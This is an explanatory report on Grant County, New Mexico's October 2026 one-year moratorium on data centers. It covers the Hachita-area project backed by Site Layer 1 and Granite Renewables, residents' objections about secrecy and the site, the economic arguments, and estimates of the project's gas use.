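# The one-year data center moratorium in Grant County, New Mexico

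## The proposed data center and the commission's vote

On Thursday, October 22, 2026, the county commission of Grant County, in southwestern New Mexico, approved a one-year moratorium on data centers. The commission is the elected board that governs the county and passes its ordinances, or local laws. A developer who hopes to build a data center in the far south of the county spoke at the meeting before the vote, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Grant County commissioners approve data center moratorium* (2026). Residents had first learned of the project exactly eight weeks earlier, from a legal notice in the local newspaper.

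Grant County has 27,856 people, according to the Census figure in MyTown's *Grant County, NM*, and its commission meets in Silver City. The county is roughly a rectangle, with a panhandle that runs south between Hidalgo and Luna counties. Nick Seibel, editor and publisher of the *Silver City Daily Press*, said in KRWG's radio interview *A new data center proposed in Grant County and more* that the panhandle dates from the county's early days, when people there wanted a piece of the transcontinental railroad inside the county line. The developer's site is about 11.8 miles west-northwest of Hachita, a small community in the panhandle, according to Silver City Radio's daily bulletin, *Local News* (2026). Some reports place the project near Hachita and others near Playas, another small community in the area, but they refer to the same project.

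### Data centers, remote land and moratoriums

A data center is a building or campus of computers that store and process data. Some are the size of a closet and others the size of a warehouse, according to *Commissioners OK 6-month data center moratorium*, a McDowell News report on a pause in North Carolina. Deborah Kapiloff's *Data Center Impacts in New Mexico*, prepared for state legislators, groups data centers by use. An enterprise data center serves the organization that owns it, while a colocation center has many tenants. Edge centers are located near their users to reduce delays. Extremely large centers, called hyperscale, often handle cloud computing and AI.

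AI is a big part of why developers now want so many very large data centers. Training an AI model takes a great many processors running at once, and answering users' requests afterwards takes more of them. WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* reports that about 3,000 new data centers are planned or under construction in the United States. In New Mexico, developers have proposed data centers in nearly every corner of the state, from Raton on the Colorado line to the Mexican border, according to KANW's *Santa Fe County becomes latest New Mexico community to adopt data center* (2026).

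The ranchland near Hachita may appeal to a developer because a large data center campus needs a lot of land and electricity. A developer that generates its own electricity on site does not have to wait for a utility to supply it, so empty land near a gas pipeline becomes a candidate. Weak local rules may also attract developers. A commissioner in rural Hill County, Texas, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that data center developers had "found a sweet spot" in a state with limited regulation and limited enforcement. Hill County was approving its own pause at the time, so this is one side's view of the developers' motives. Silver City resident Oly Perez told Searchlight New Mexico that Grant County fit a pattern of places that are "rural, remote, not a lot of stuff happening."

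Even so, remote desert is an unusual choice. Project Jupiter is the New Mexico project most often compared with the Hachita proposal. It is a huge campus under construction at Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, and its tenants will be Oracle and OpenAI. Ahmed Saeed, a data center expert at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told WNYC that Jupiter's size, on-site power and remote location set it apart from most other data centers. "It's bizarre to me why that site was selected," Saeed said. The Hachita project would share at least the remote location and on-site power.

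It is unclear whether the data center would have the same customers. Neither Searchlight New Mexico, in its long account of September 9, nor Silver City Radio, in its October 12 summary of the developer's plans, named a customer or said what the computers would do. AI would be a reasonable guess for a project on this scale.

A moratorium is a temporary government halt on accepting or approving a kind of project. Local governments usually adopt one to gain time to change their zoning or write new regulations, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. The institute favors such pauses, but the law firm Perkins Coie describes them similarly in *The Rack Report* (2026), calling them regulatory "time-outs" and distinguishing them from outright bans. Several New Mexico counties had adopted pauses before Grant County did. State lawmakers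 have since taken up the idea too. Gentin and Bates (2026) reported on December 2, in *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, that legislators were working out how long a moratorium should last and what rules should follow it.

### The notice of August 27

The proposal became public on August 27, 2026, when Site Layer 1, LLC, published a legal notice in the *Silver City Daily Press* that it intended to seek an air quality permit for a data center. Companies in New Mexico need this permit from the state Environment Department before they build equipment that emits regulated pollutants above set amounts. Site Layer 1 needed one because, as Seibel told KRWG, it planned to install large gas-powered generating units.

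The company listed the pollutants and wrote that it planned to apply by October 1. It also said the plant would run around the clock all year, as Perez pointed out to Searchlight New Mexico. The only contact it gave for questions was a street address in midtown Manhattan. Allyson Siwik, who directs a local environmental nonprofit called the Gila Resources Information Project, was campaigning against the project. She said "pretty much all we know is what is in the public notice." The notice did not mention water, and Silver City Radio reported on September 9 that the water source and the cooling system were still unknown. Seibel called water "a big question mark."

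The project first surfaced in the back pages of a newspaper partly because the developer had not asked the county for anything. Project Jupiter's developers came before local officials because they sought incentives from local government. According to Seibel, the Hachita developer had made no such request and, apart from the air permit, had not yet filed for the approvals it would need. Todd Schulke, a co-founder of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told Searchlight New Mexico that the project "came out of the blue" and that, as far as opponents knew, nobody had talked to local politicians either.

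The public had known about the proposal for less than two weeks, but the landowner and the Environment Department had known for much longer. The data center would stand on the ranch of Hurt Cattle Co., an old family operation that extends almost 35 miles from the Mexican border toward Hachita. Lawrence Hurt, of the company, told Searchlight New Mexico on September 8 that conversations with the developers had started more than a year before, which means by the summer of 2025 at the latest. The Environment Department had heard from a developer in December of that year.

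The ranch is a mix of private, federal and state land. If any part of the project would stand on public land, the agency in charge of that land would have its own say. In early September, the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, turned down a different data center, a solar-powered one at Spaceport America. The Hachita site is next to the Continental Divide Trail and close to the El Paso Natural Gas pipeline system. Schulke put the distance to the pipeline at two miles and did not think it was a coincidence, which seems right because the plant would burn gas.

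### Who is behind the project

Three company names come up in connection with the site, and the evidence tying them together is uneven. Nearly all of it comes from the September 9 account in Searchlight New Mexico, which drew partly on research by Schulke and Siwik.

Site Layer 1, LLC, which placed the notice, registered with the state on February 5, 2026, as a foreign limited liability company. "Foreign" here means only that its owners formed it in another state, Delaware. Its Manhattan address was an empty floor of an office tower.

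Corner Venture Capital, a multibillion-dollar investment firm, lists the same address as Site Layer 1 on its LinkedIn page. Schulke and Siwik also searched filings with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and found two projects with matching names, Site Layer 2 in Logan County, Colorado, and Site Layer 4 in Platte County, Wyoming. David Katz, Corner's director of legal, had authorized both. These filings concern the sister projects, so they connect Corner to Site Layer 1 only through the matching names. Together, the address and filings are good evidence that Corner backs Site Layer 1, but they don't show whether it contributes money, management, or both.

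Granite Renewables has done the visible work on the project. Hurt named it as the developer that had approached the ranch. Granite contacted the Environment Department in December 2025, and a department spokesperson, Drew Goretzka, named the company when telling reporters in September that nobody had yet applied for the air permit. Granite's director of operations, Blake Marcus, had presented the Wyoming project as its "project developer" and had spoken in support of the Colorado one. The minutes of a commissioners' work session on October 14, 2025, confirm only that Marcus attended, and they list no company beside the name (Logan County, 2025). Marcus's brother Ian founded Granite and runs it. Their mother works for SWCA Environmental Consultants, a consultant on the Grant County project. The family tie does not by itself show that anything is wrong with the consultant's work, though opponents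 may well want to ask about it.

As of September 9, nobody outside the companies could say how Corner and Granite were connected. Both are associated with Site Layers 2 and 4, and neither answered reporters' calls and emails. An investor could have set up a separate company for each site and left the local work to a developer, but other arrangements would also fit the facts. On October 7, Silver City Radio announced that commissioners would hear from the developer, which it named as Site Layer One. Five days later, the station reported that Granite Renewables had presented the project. Site Layer One and Granite are evidently part of the same proposal, whatever the contracts between the companies may be.

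### From the notice to the vote

Opposition formed within days. By early September, residents had held a "No Data Centers in Grant County" meeting in Silver City, where they wrote letters and made posters. At this stage they objected to the likely environmental impact and, at least as much, to how little anyone had told them.

On Friday, September 4, James Kenney, who heads the state Environment Department, told the prospective applicants by email that meeting the minimum notice requirements was "insufficient community engagement for a data center project," citing the overwhelming public response. He urged them to list the officials and community leaders they had met before filing the notice, with dates, and to share whatever they had presented to the community. He said they should do much more of this outreach before the next phase of permitting. Searchlight New Mexico, which reported the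 email, attributed the department's attention to the speed of the local response, a plausible explanation since Kenney also cited the public response.

Meanwhile, County Commissioner Nancy Stephens was proposing a one-year moratorium, which she hoped to put on the commission's agenda for September 24. She modeled it on the ordinance that Socorro County had passed in June, covered in KANW's *New Mexico county adopts yearlong data center moratorium* (2026). The year would give the county time to study the costs and benefits of data centers and develop regulations, Silver City Radio reported. Many residents were also urging the commission to adopt a moratorium, according to Seibel. By September 16, commissioners in neighboring Hidalgo County had already approved an ordinance regulating data centers rather than a moratorium, Silver City Radio reported.

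The matter was still unsettled in Grant County after September 24. In early October the commissioners were still considering the moratorium and had arranged to hear from the developer before deciding, on Thursday, October 8, according to Silver City Radio. The permit had also made little progress. Site Layer 1 had planned to apply by October 1, but after that date the Environment Department was still calling for more community engagement before it would consider a permit.

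In September, newspaper reporters who had only the August notice to go on called the project a natural gas-powered data center. Granite Renewables described it rather differently to the commissioners, presumably at the October 8 meeting. According to Silver City Radio, the company spoke of a large solar-powered facility with 714 megawatts of solar power, battery storage, and natural gas generators for supplemental power. Santa Fe County (2026) equates one megawatt with the electricity use of roughly 1,000 homes, but this somewhat overstates what solar panels supply, because their rating is for full sun.

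The design may have changed in those six weeks, but not necessarily. An air quality permit concerns equipment that pollutes, so a company planning both solar panels and gas generators would have reason to describe only the generators in its notice, and readers would naturally picture a gas plant. Alternatively, the developer may have added the solar power, or begun to emphasize it, after the reaction in Silver City. The answer depends on how many hours a year the generators would run, which the word "supplemental" does not specify. Granite also told the commissioners that the project was still at the feasibility stage, when a developer is working out whether it can be built.

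On October 14, Seibel discussed a possible moratorium for Silver City in KRWG's *A data center explores a potential future in Grant County and more* (2026). The town would need its own measure because the county's proposal applied only to unincorporated areas, which lie outside the limits of any town or village.

The commission took up the ordinance at its regular meeting on October 22, for which it had scheduled a public hearing on the moratorium. As proposed, the moratorium would restrict data centers, and the infrastructure that directly supports them, on unincorporated land for one year. The Hurt ranch is well outside any town, so a data center there is the kind of project the ordinance describes. The developer addressed the commissioners again, and they approved the moratorium.

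## The case for the pause

The people who asked for the moratorium wanted different things from it. Some were angry that they had heard about the project so late and knew so little about it. Others thought the desert around Hachita was the wrong place for a data center. Commissioner Nancy Stephens, who proposed the ordinance, wanted time to study data centers and write rules for them. One person could hold all of these views, but they call for different remedies, and a one-year delay suits some of them much better than others.

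### Secrecy

In Searchlight New Mexico's *Grant County residents raise alarm over secretive proposed data center*, Allyson Siwik called transparency "a big issue" and said the lack of information was a huge concern. Oly Perez described an overwhelming feeling that everything was "moving too fast" to examine the effects properly, and asked for "a second just to even evaluate" whether residents wanted the project. This is a modest request that someone undecided about the data center could also make.

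The complaint rests partly on Lawrence Hurt's remark that talks with the developers had started more than a year earlier. That alone doesn't show much, because developers normally approach landowners in private and have little to announce until they know whether a site will work. The delay after Granite Renewables contacted the Environment Department in December 2025 is harder to excuse. By then the company thought the project definite enough to raise with a state regulator, yet about eight more months passed before the legal notice. As far as Todd Schulke and other opponents knew, nobody talked to local politicians during that time.

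Something similar may have happened in Colorado. Trae Miller runs the economic development corporation in Logan County, where Granite also proposed a data center, and might have expected to hear of the project early. But Miller did not learn of it until September, apparently of 2025, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *Massive Data Center Slated for Northeastern Colorado?*. Miller thought very large data centers were a good fit for rural areas. Two counties are too few to show a pattern, and Miller may have found out soon after Granite began work there. Still, the Colorado case makes it slightly less likely that the silence in Grant County was an oversight.

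Residents did, however, read the legal notice before the company had applied for a permit, and eight weeks after it appeared they had a moratorium. They were perhaps lucky to have their local newspaper. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Data Centers in the Land of Diminished Local News* (2026), a local journalist said that at least some big companies look for "news deserts," places with little local reporting, because they face less scrutiny there. Grant County may be rural and remote, as Perez said, but it isn't a news desert. The editor of the paper that printed the notice discussed the project on public radio within two weeks. In a county without a newspaper, the same notice might have gone unread until construction began.

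James Kenney's email of September 4 gave the complaint official backing, though on a narrow point. Kenney accused the company of doing no more than the rules required, not of breaking them. The request for a list of officials the developers had already met was pointed. If Schulke was right that nobody had spoken to local politicians, the developers would have few names to send back, or none.

Kenney's requests all concerned contact with the public. A company could satisfy every one of them and still have chosen a site that its neighbors think unsuitable. The email therefore supports Siwik and Perez on how the developers had behaved, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the data center should exist.

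Disclosure could settle much of this argument, and the developer had disclosed some details before the vote. It addressed the commissioners twice in October and gave them a figure for the project's solar capacity, which the August notice had not mentioned. More details would come with the permit application. Drew Goretzka, the Environment Department's spokesperson, told Searchlight New Mexico that the department would not know the specifics until the company applied. Residents want the details before the project goes any further, but a developer produces many of them as the project advances.

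A year's pause gives residents time to ask questions, but doesn't by itself oblige a company to answer them. It may help indirectly, since a developer who has to wait has a reason to win residents over. Supporters could also argue that early figures are of little use without time to check them. The Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use* reports that Project Jupiter's developers spoke of 700 to 900 megawatts when its host county approved their bonds, and later sought permits for as much as 2,800.

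### The site

Siwik also objected to the location. The area is prone to dust storms, Siwik told Searchlight New Mexico, and these could carry pollution from the plant toward other communities in the region. It also has some of the region's darkest night skies, which astronomical observatories in neighboring Hidalgo County depend on. The data center would be right next to the Continental Divide Trail, a hiking route that runs from the Mexican border to Canada. Its water would presumably come from underground, since the area is desert. Siwik named the Hachita Basin as the source and gave a high estimate of the possible use, though by early September nobody had applied for the water rights.

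Perez added that a plant running around the clock would be "a constant to our environment." Its noise and light would matter more near Hachita, which is empty, quiet and dark, than beside a highway, where there is already noise and light.

A developer could address some of these objections more easily than others. The objection about dark skies is probably the easiest to meet. Operators can shield outdoor lights, point them downward and switch off those they don't need, and a county can require all of this. The site would still be brighter than it is now, but the observatories might find that acceptable. Water use depends on the cooling system, and some systems use far less than others. An opponent who objects only to heavy pumping from the basin should in principle accept a plant that pumps very little.

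The dust argument is the least developed. Siwik gave no estimate of how much pollution would travel or how far, and strong wind dilutes pollution as well as carrying it. Assessing the argument properly would require a model of where the emissions would go and an estimate of how many hours the generators would run.

Better engineering can't do much to protect the trail. Hikers walk there for the emptiness, and a large industrial site next to the path would end that for some distance, however clean it was. The plan Granite described to the commissioners in October might make this worse. If solar panels supplied most of the power, the project would burn less gas and pollute the air less, but 714 megawatts of panels would cover thousands of acres and could spoil the view.

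Many of the people affected would live outside Grant County. The observatories are in Hidalgo County, and the panhandle is narrow enough that dust leaving the site could soon blow over someone else's land. Hidalgo County has its own ordinance regulating data centers, but it doesn't apply to a site on the Grant County side of the line. Grant County's commissioners were the nearest local officials with a say, which is a decent reason for them to take their time. It isn't a reason to expect a different answer after a year, because the trail and the dust will still be there in October 2027.

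### Time to write rules

Stephens focused more on the county than on this developer, arguing that a county struggles to judge an application well without rules written for data centers. If the commission waits until an application arrives, it has to draft the rules and judge the project at the same time, while a company and its lawyers press for an answer.

Socorro County, whose ordinance Stephens took as a model, shows why the problem can be acute in ranching country. According to KANW, the county had no zoning regulations because its farmers and ranchers had historically rejected being told by the government what to do on their land. Then a Canadian technology executive proposed a data center and solar array on 10,000 acres. The Socorro commissioners halted such projects for a year and began creating a committee of residents and experts to use that time to study data centers and advise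 the county on rules.

Officials elsewhere in the state have made the same argument and said that they weren't refusing anything. The city of Raton had signed a memorandum of understanding with a data center company before its commission considered a moratorium. Commissioner Sally Anne Hoger said the city's leaders did not mean to keep data centers out, but she wanted the safeguards in place before the city seriously considered proposals, according to States Newsroom's *Small northern New Mexico city postpones decision on data center moratorium*. Santa Fe County adopted its pause with no proposal pending. Its commissioners told KANW that they wanted to be "proactive," and gave the staff 18 months to develop regulations on water, energy, noise and other matters.

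Grant County's one-year pause is about twice the 180-day minimum that the AI Now Institute recommends to give a community a meaningful chance to hear about the issue and take part. A year may still be too short. Santa Fe County also started with 12 months, then extended its pause to 18 in response to public comments. Grant County has allowed itself less time, and a developer was already interested in building there. The state legislature's 60-day session begins in January 2027, according to Gentin and Bates, so the county could know by spring what the state intends to require of data centers. It would then have about half of its year left to write rules for anything the state doesn't cover.

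One objection is that a county can write rules without a pause. Commissioners in Klickitat County, Washington, declined to adopt a moratorium partly for this reason. One of them, Lori Zoller, said it would add another layer of process and delay the ordinance the county was trying to finish, according to Gorge Radio's *Klickitat Commissioners Reiterate Reasons For No Data Center Moratorium*. Hidalgo County's experience supports Zoller's point about speed, though it doesn't show whether the resulting regulations are any good. The county was still considering a moratorium in early September, Nick Seibel told KRWG, but it chose regulations instead and had them in place more than a month before Grant County had its pause.

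Zoller's objection seems weaker in Grant County than in Klickitat County. Zoller's colleague Ron Ihrig did not expect a rush of applications there, so that county had little to lose by accepting applications while it drafted its rules. Grant County already had a particular company to deal with. Without a pause, that company might have sought county approvals while the commissioners were still drafting, and perhaps gained the right to be judged under the old rules. Of the arguments for the pause, Stephens's also best fits a temporary measure. Rules take a limited time to write, and this reason for the pause ends once the county has written them. A commissioner could consistently vote for the moratorium on this ground and approve the Hachita project a year later.

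### Supporters who would rather not have the project

Many supporters would disagree with that commissioner. The residents' meeting in Silver City was called "No Data Centers in Grant County," which rules out even a well-designed one. In other counties, people who supported a pause often wanted something longer. Socorro County resident Allan Sauter said the growth would only "make a few people rich" and hoped the project would not come back like a vampire once the moratorium expired, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Socorro County Officials in New Mexico Agree to Vote on Data Center*.

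The same happened in Sierra County, where more than 60 people came to a hearing. About half spoke against data centers, citing their electricity and water needs and the damage they might do, according to Sierra County Citizen's *Sierra County commissioners unanimously endorse 18-month moratorium to thwart data center*. Commissioner Hank Hopkins had proposed only to study a moratorium on large data centers. After the hearing, he moved for an 18-month halt covering data centers of any size on private land. Opponents had objected to data centers themselves, and the commission voted on nothing stronger than a delay that day.

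Siwik and Schulke's interest in open process is long-standing and looks sincere. Siwik's organization, the Gila Resources Information Project, dates from 1998 and lists "informed public participation in resource use decisions" among its aims. The two had also worked on an earlier campaign against a plan to divert water from the Gila River. Siwik, then speaking for the Gila Conservation Coalition, complained that the public could not comment properly on a project whose specifics were impossible to understand. Schulke called the proposal "little better than a cartoon" and said it could dry out the river further.

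Better drawings would have answered only one of the two objections in Schulke's remark about the diversion. The campaign at Hachita seems similar. If Granite published its water source, its customer and its generators' running hours, Siwik and Schulke would have much less reason to complain of secrecy, but they would very likely still oppose the data center. People who oppose a project can fairly object to how its developers went about it, and can fairly support a pause that falls short of what they want. But such supporters hope that the year ends in a refusal or that the developer gives up first, whereas Stephens's stated purpose was to have rules ready by the end of the moratorium.

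## The case for the project and against a pause

Granite Renewables made its case to Grant County's commissioners in October mostly by describing its power supply, judging by Silver City Radio's report on the first of the developer's two appearances. Putting the solar panels ahead of the gas generators was a sensible way to answer concerns about air pollution, but residents and environmental advocates kept raising those concerns, as well as concerns about water.

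The landowner also has an interest in the project. Lawrence Hurt described more than a year of talks with a developer to Searchlight New Mexico, so the family is presumably open to a deal. It could lease or sell at least the private part of its cattle ranch, and a pause delays that income by a year or more. A neighbor could fairly reply that the noise and light would reach beyond the ranch.

The radio report on the October presentation gave no figures for jobs, taxes or water. Granite discussed all three with Colorado officials a year earlier, and that discussion is a good guide to what the company thinks it can offer a rural county.

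### What Granite told Logan County, Colorado

Blake Marcus, Granite's director of operations, and Ben Gager of SWCA Environmental Consultants met the commissioners of Logan County, Colorado, on October 14, 2025. The county's minutes name both companies. The project they discussed is presumably the one that securities filings call Site Layer 2. Marcus spoke only about the Colorado site, and nothing he said commits anyone to anything near Hachita.

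Marcus said the Colorado data center would be one of the largest projects in the western United States, at close to 2,000 megawatts. Granite planned 1,000 megawatts of gas generation on site, a large supply from the grid, 630 megawatts of solar power and 1,800 megawatt-hours of battery storage. The solar panels were optional "ancillary power" that might come later and in stages, depending on how fast the customer wanted to grow. A year later in Grant County, Granite put solar first and called the gas supplemental. The two designs may really differ, since southern New Mexico has more sun.

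At least one of the claims looks wrong. According to the minutes, Marcus said the batteries could run the data center for "at least one or two days" if the power failed. But if the whole site drew a gigawatt, 1,800 megawatt-hours of storage would last less than two hours. It would run one 75-megawatt warehouse for 24 hours, and Marcus said that data centers go up one such warehouse at a time. He may have meant only the first warehouse, or the minutes may misstate his claim.

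Marcus said the site would need one to three million gallons of water to fill or top up a closed cooling system, and that Granite would buy it commercially and not take it from farmers. The plan relies on outside air being cold enough to cool the site for most of the year, which is more plausible in northeastern Colorado than in the desert near the Mexican border.

Marcus estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 people would work on construction over about two years and the finished data center would have 50 to 100 permanent employees. Granite would improve the roads at its own expense and accept a decommissioning bond, which is money set aside to clear the site and return it to its earlier use even if the owner goes bankrupt.

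The bond matters because Granite did not plan to own the data center alone. Marcus called the company a "greenfield" developer, meaning one that prepares an empty site and brings in a buyer, such as Oracle, Google or Meta, before construction. If Granite works the same way in New Mexico, that may be why nobody has named a customer for the Hachita project. A different company would then have to keep most of Granite's promises, so a county that wants to rely on them would need a contract or permit that binds whoever takes over.

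Marcus said developers were looking at places like Logan County because land and energy near cities had become very expensive and permits there were hard to get. Granite was therefore moving early into areas with "easier permitting requirements and more access to energy." He meant this as a compliment to the county, but opponents of data centers often make much the same point when they accuse developers of seeking out places with weak rules.

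The commissioners were about to pause applications for wind, solar and large data centers, and Marcus had come to ask about timing. Granite faced a January 1 deadline for a costly application to connect to the grid. Unless it could see a path to a county permit by then, it would put its resources into other sites. It was considering several in Colorado, Wyoming and New Mexico. Commissioner Jim Yahn replied that the board had not known about the project when it announced the moratorium. The county attorney wanted a six-month moratorium so that the board would not have to extend it, but Yahn said the county could deal with data centers first.

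Marcus and Gager also offered to recommend regulations from other counties that Logan County could adopt. Yahn answered that each county has particular things to protect. Rules that an applicant recommends may be good, but a county with a two-person planning and building staff would need someone independent to confirm that. Yahn's partial solution, to which Marcus had no objection, was to hire outside reviewers for each application and charge the applicant for them.

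Logan County imposed its moratorium that month. Its commissioners hoped to keep it brief, and board chair Mike Brownell said they had first considered 60 days "to get our ducks in a row." In mid-December 2025, according to an account by Allen Best republished in the Pagosa Daily Post, the county was still revising its regulations and the data center was still a proposal.

The Wyoming project, Site Layer 4 in Platte County, matters to Grant County mainly because it competes for the same developer's attention. Granite contacted New Mexico's Environment Department two months after the pause in Logan County, Colorado, which fits Marcus's warning that the company would turn to other sites. But the talks with Hurt had begun before that pause, so Granite was probably pursuing several sites at once and would have come to New Mexico anyway.

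### What a data center could do for Grant County's economy

Grant County has reason to want new business. Mining and government drive its economy, according to Harvard Growth Lab's *Identifying local opportunities* (2025). The county once had more people than Santa Fe or Doña Ana County, but its population has fallen for two decades. Total output has swung between sharp growth and steep decline, as one might expect where mining matters so much, and was slightly below its 2013 peak when the study came out. Annual income per person is $30,395, according to the Census figures in MyTown.

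In principle, a data center is the kind of business Grant County should welcome. The Growth Lab stresses what it calls tradable income, the money a place earns by selling things beyond its borders, because this pays for everything residents buy from outside. A data center would sell almost all its services to customers elsewhere, and its income wouldn't depend on the price of metals. But the money helps the county only if some of it stays there as wages, local purchases, payments to landowners or taxes.

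Little of the investment would stay as wages. Granite estimated 50 to 100 permanent jobs in Colorado, which Marcus called conservative. Andrew Fritzer, who heads the board of Logan County's economic development corporation, gave the same range and a potential investment of $15 billion, or at least $150 million for each permanent job. The Growth Lab found that colleges, universities and professional schools had been adding nearly 62 jobs a year in Grant, Hidalgo and Luna counties. On Granite's Colorado figures, a data center would provide about as many permanent jobs as those schools add in one or two years.

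Trae Miller, who directs the Logan County corporation, had a good answer to this. Miller told Best that city officials don't get excited about so few jobs, but that in a rural area the number is meaningful without being overwhelming. Fifty well-paid technicians would be noticeable around Hachita, though it is less clear whether they would come from Grant County. Marcus said Granite could offer classes at the local junior college in Colorado, and a similar arrangement might work in Silver City, which has a university.

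Construction would employ many more people, but not for long. Joan Baker, who works for the construction union Local 412, had formed a nonprofit to train "disengaged youth" from four New Mexico counties for construction work. At the hearing on Sierra County's moratorium, she asked, "Once I come into town and I train them, where will they work?" They would probably work in Santa Teresa, El Paso or Pecos, Texas, where companies are building data centers, according to the Sierra County Citizen. It's a fair point that young people will leave for these jobs if nobody creates any closer to home. But Marcus told Logan County that Granite would bring in most of its construction workers from elsewhere because the work is so specialized. Training like Baker's could change that only if it started well before construction did.

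Grant County might also struggle to house the newcomers. Its housing stock has barely grown since 2014. A quarter of its homes are vacant, but the Growth Lab found that most of these are not for rent or sale. The site is also a long way from the county's main cluster of businesses, around Silver City and Bayard. Construction workers near Hachita might well spend their wages in Deming or Lordsburg, which are in other counties.

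Taxes are a much better argument for the project than jobs. In fiscal 2023, the county's local government collected $17.6 million in taxes and spent $154.6 million, about $33 million more than its total revenue, according to MyTown. One year's gap doesn't prove a lasting shortage, since a government can draw on savings or borrow for a large project. But if the Hachita data center cost $15 billion, as Fritzer expected in Colorado, and paid the county 0.1% of that annually, the county would receive $15 million a year, almost as much as all the taxes it collected in fiscal 2023.

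But no such payment is on offer, and Yahn's questions in Colorado suggest how a county could end up with far less. Yahn worried that state exemptions might keep Logan County from collecting any tax on the project for 20 years. Marcus agreed that exemptions existed, said Granite's attorneys would have to explain them, and pointed to payments in lieu of taxes, which a company negotiates directly with a county. These can be generous, but the amount depends on how well the county bargains. In Grant County, the developer had not asked for any incentives by September. It may have been willing to pay ordinary taxes, or it may not yet have reached the stage of asking for incentives.

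Connie Brown told the Sierra County commissioners that residents had expected huge financial benefits from Spaceport America, New Mexico's commercial spaceport, but now paid a quarter-percent tax to support it. "Promises, especially from strangers, can be empty," Brown said. Grant County wouldn't necessarily take on the same kind of cost, because a data center would be a private project and the spaceport is a public one. Brown's warning applies more to revenue forecasts, which a county should treat skeptically until somebody has committed to them in writing.

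There is also some risk of replacing one unstable industry with another. Best's account mentions critics who think investors are putting too much money into data centers and will leave the country with many empty buildings. Marcus expected the Colorado project to last 40 years. If the critics are right, a county that relied on a data center for revenue would have the same trouble it has had with mining. A decommissioning bond would pay only for clearing the site.

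### Objections to pausing at all

Some people oppose moratoriums without backing any particular data center. In *Data Centers Can Work For Local Communities*, the columnist Sherry Robinson (2026) asked for a "rational discussion" and blamed hysteria for the pressure on Socorro County to pause a proposal from Green Data, a Canadian company that wanted to draw water from the desert air. The idea startled Robinson, but she thought it deserved study, and she mentioned another company that had offered to run a data center in Gallup on wastewater. Companies make such offers because they want to build, so Robinson believed New Mexico had some leverage and should use it.

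Robinson criticizes the industry for communicating poorly. Robinson was once a spokesperson for an electric utility on a geothermal project that failed because of poor communication and public opposition, and thinks data center engineers are making the same mistake. Robinson believes they explain themselves badly but aren't trying to deceive anyone. At the Sierra County hearing, however, Alice Hutchins of Truth or Consequences accused Green Data's chief executive, Jason Bak, of "stonewalling, misinformation and blatant lies." Hutchins said Bak had not replied when a state legislator asked about water, energy and the economic effects. Even if Robinson is right about the engineers' motives, residents can't judge a project that its developers haven't properly explained.

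Robinson spends much of the column arguing against refusing data centers, but a moratorium only pauses them. New Mexico Tech, the university in Socorro, had agreed to explore Green Data's proposal, and Robinson reported that this could take a year. Socorro County's moratorium also lasts a year, so the university could study the proposal during the pause if Green Data was willing to wait for the result.

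At the Sierra County hearing, Nate Stephens, a developer in Truth or Consequences, said, "A moratorium is not a strategy, it is a pause." He wanted the county to set up a task force on its resources instead. He believed that one area of the county had geothermal energy, deep brackish water and valuable minerals, which together could support a new kind of industrial district.

Nancy Stephens, the Grant County commissioner, could accept almost all of this, since a task force could help write the regulations that the pause is meant to produce. Nate Stephens's objection would be serious if the county let most of the year pass without doing that work, because it would have delayed a possible source of income and be no better prepared to judge the next application.

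Raton, in northern New Mexico, tried something closer to what Nate Stephens wanted. In February, its city commission voted 3-1 for a preliminary agreement with Atterix, a Colorado company that proposed to turn an old K-Mart into a data center. Atterix would spend six months on a feasibility study and then report back, according to News From The States. This approach gives a town some information without excluding any developer, and it seems reasonable for a single building. But the developer conducts the study, and the agreement wouldn't stop a second company from applying in the meantime. Raton later considered a moratorium anyway.

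The remaining objection is that developers will leave. Miller said Logan County's moratorium "sends a negative message to the market," and Marcus's warning about other sites was more direct. Robinson thinks that data centers "will be built somewhere" and that it would be "economic suicide" not to build them. Robinson's first claim is very likely true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Whether Grant County would gain from hosting a data center depends on the taxes it could collect and the water it would give up, not on whether other counties host them.

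A threat to leave is also more convincing when the developer has a better site to go to. The Hachita site has a willing, or at least interested, landowner and a gas pipeline nearby. Granite could look elsewhere in New Mexico, but several other counties have pauses too, and state lawmakers are working on another, as Gentin and Bates reported. Wyoming and Texas would still be open to it. The project was still at the feasibility stage in October, so that work might have taken up part of the year even without a moratorium.

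## How much gas and water the project would use

The public gas figures are more reliable than the water estimate that circulated in September, because they come from Site Layer 1's own legal notice and the water estimate came from an opponent of the project. The gas figures can also be checked against each other. But they describe the most gas the generators might burn, and Granite Renewables has since described the gas as a supplement to solar power.

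### From gas to electricity

Searchlight New Mexico reported that, according to the notice, the data center could consume about 2.3 million cubic feet of natural gas an hour. It would run around the clock, and its annual carbon emissions would equal those of about 282,600 cars.

These figures are probably upper limits. A company that exceeds its air permit breaks the law, so it has good reason to ask for as much as it might ever need. Project Jupiter's power supplier asked for permission to operate all 8,760 hours of the year, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Amended Notice of Public Hearing* (2026), but the permit wouldn't require it to run that much. Site Layer 1's hourly figure may also include spare generators, since a data center that makes its own electricity needs some for breakdowns and repairs.

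The heat in the gas gives a rough idea of the plant's size. American natural gas contains an average of about 1,036 British thermal units (Btu) per cubic foot, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. At 2.3 million cubic feet an hour, the generators would take in about 2.38 billion Btu an hour, which is just under 700 megawatts of heat at 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

Simple gas turbines turn roughly 35% to 40% of that heat into electricity, and large piston engines do somewhat better. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, reach about 50%. The gas in the notice would therefore produce about 245 megawatts at 35% efficiency or about 350 megawatts at 50%.

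A combined-cycle plant, which uses a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, can approach 60% efficiency and would produce about 420 megawatts. But these plants work best when they run steadily, so one would be an odd choice to back up solar panels. An output of 250 to 350 megawatts is more likely.

Project Jupiter provides a check that doesn't require assuming an efficiency. The campaign group Food & Water Watch reports that Jupiter would receive 400 million cubic feet of gas a day and could use up to 2,450 megawatts. The Hachita generators would burn about 55 million cubic feet a day, which at the same ratio of gas to power would yield about 340 megawatts. That is close to the top of the range, as expected, because Jupiter plans to use fuel cells.

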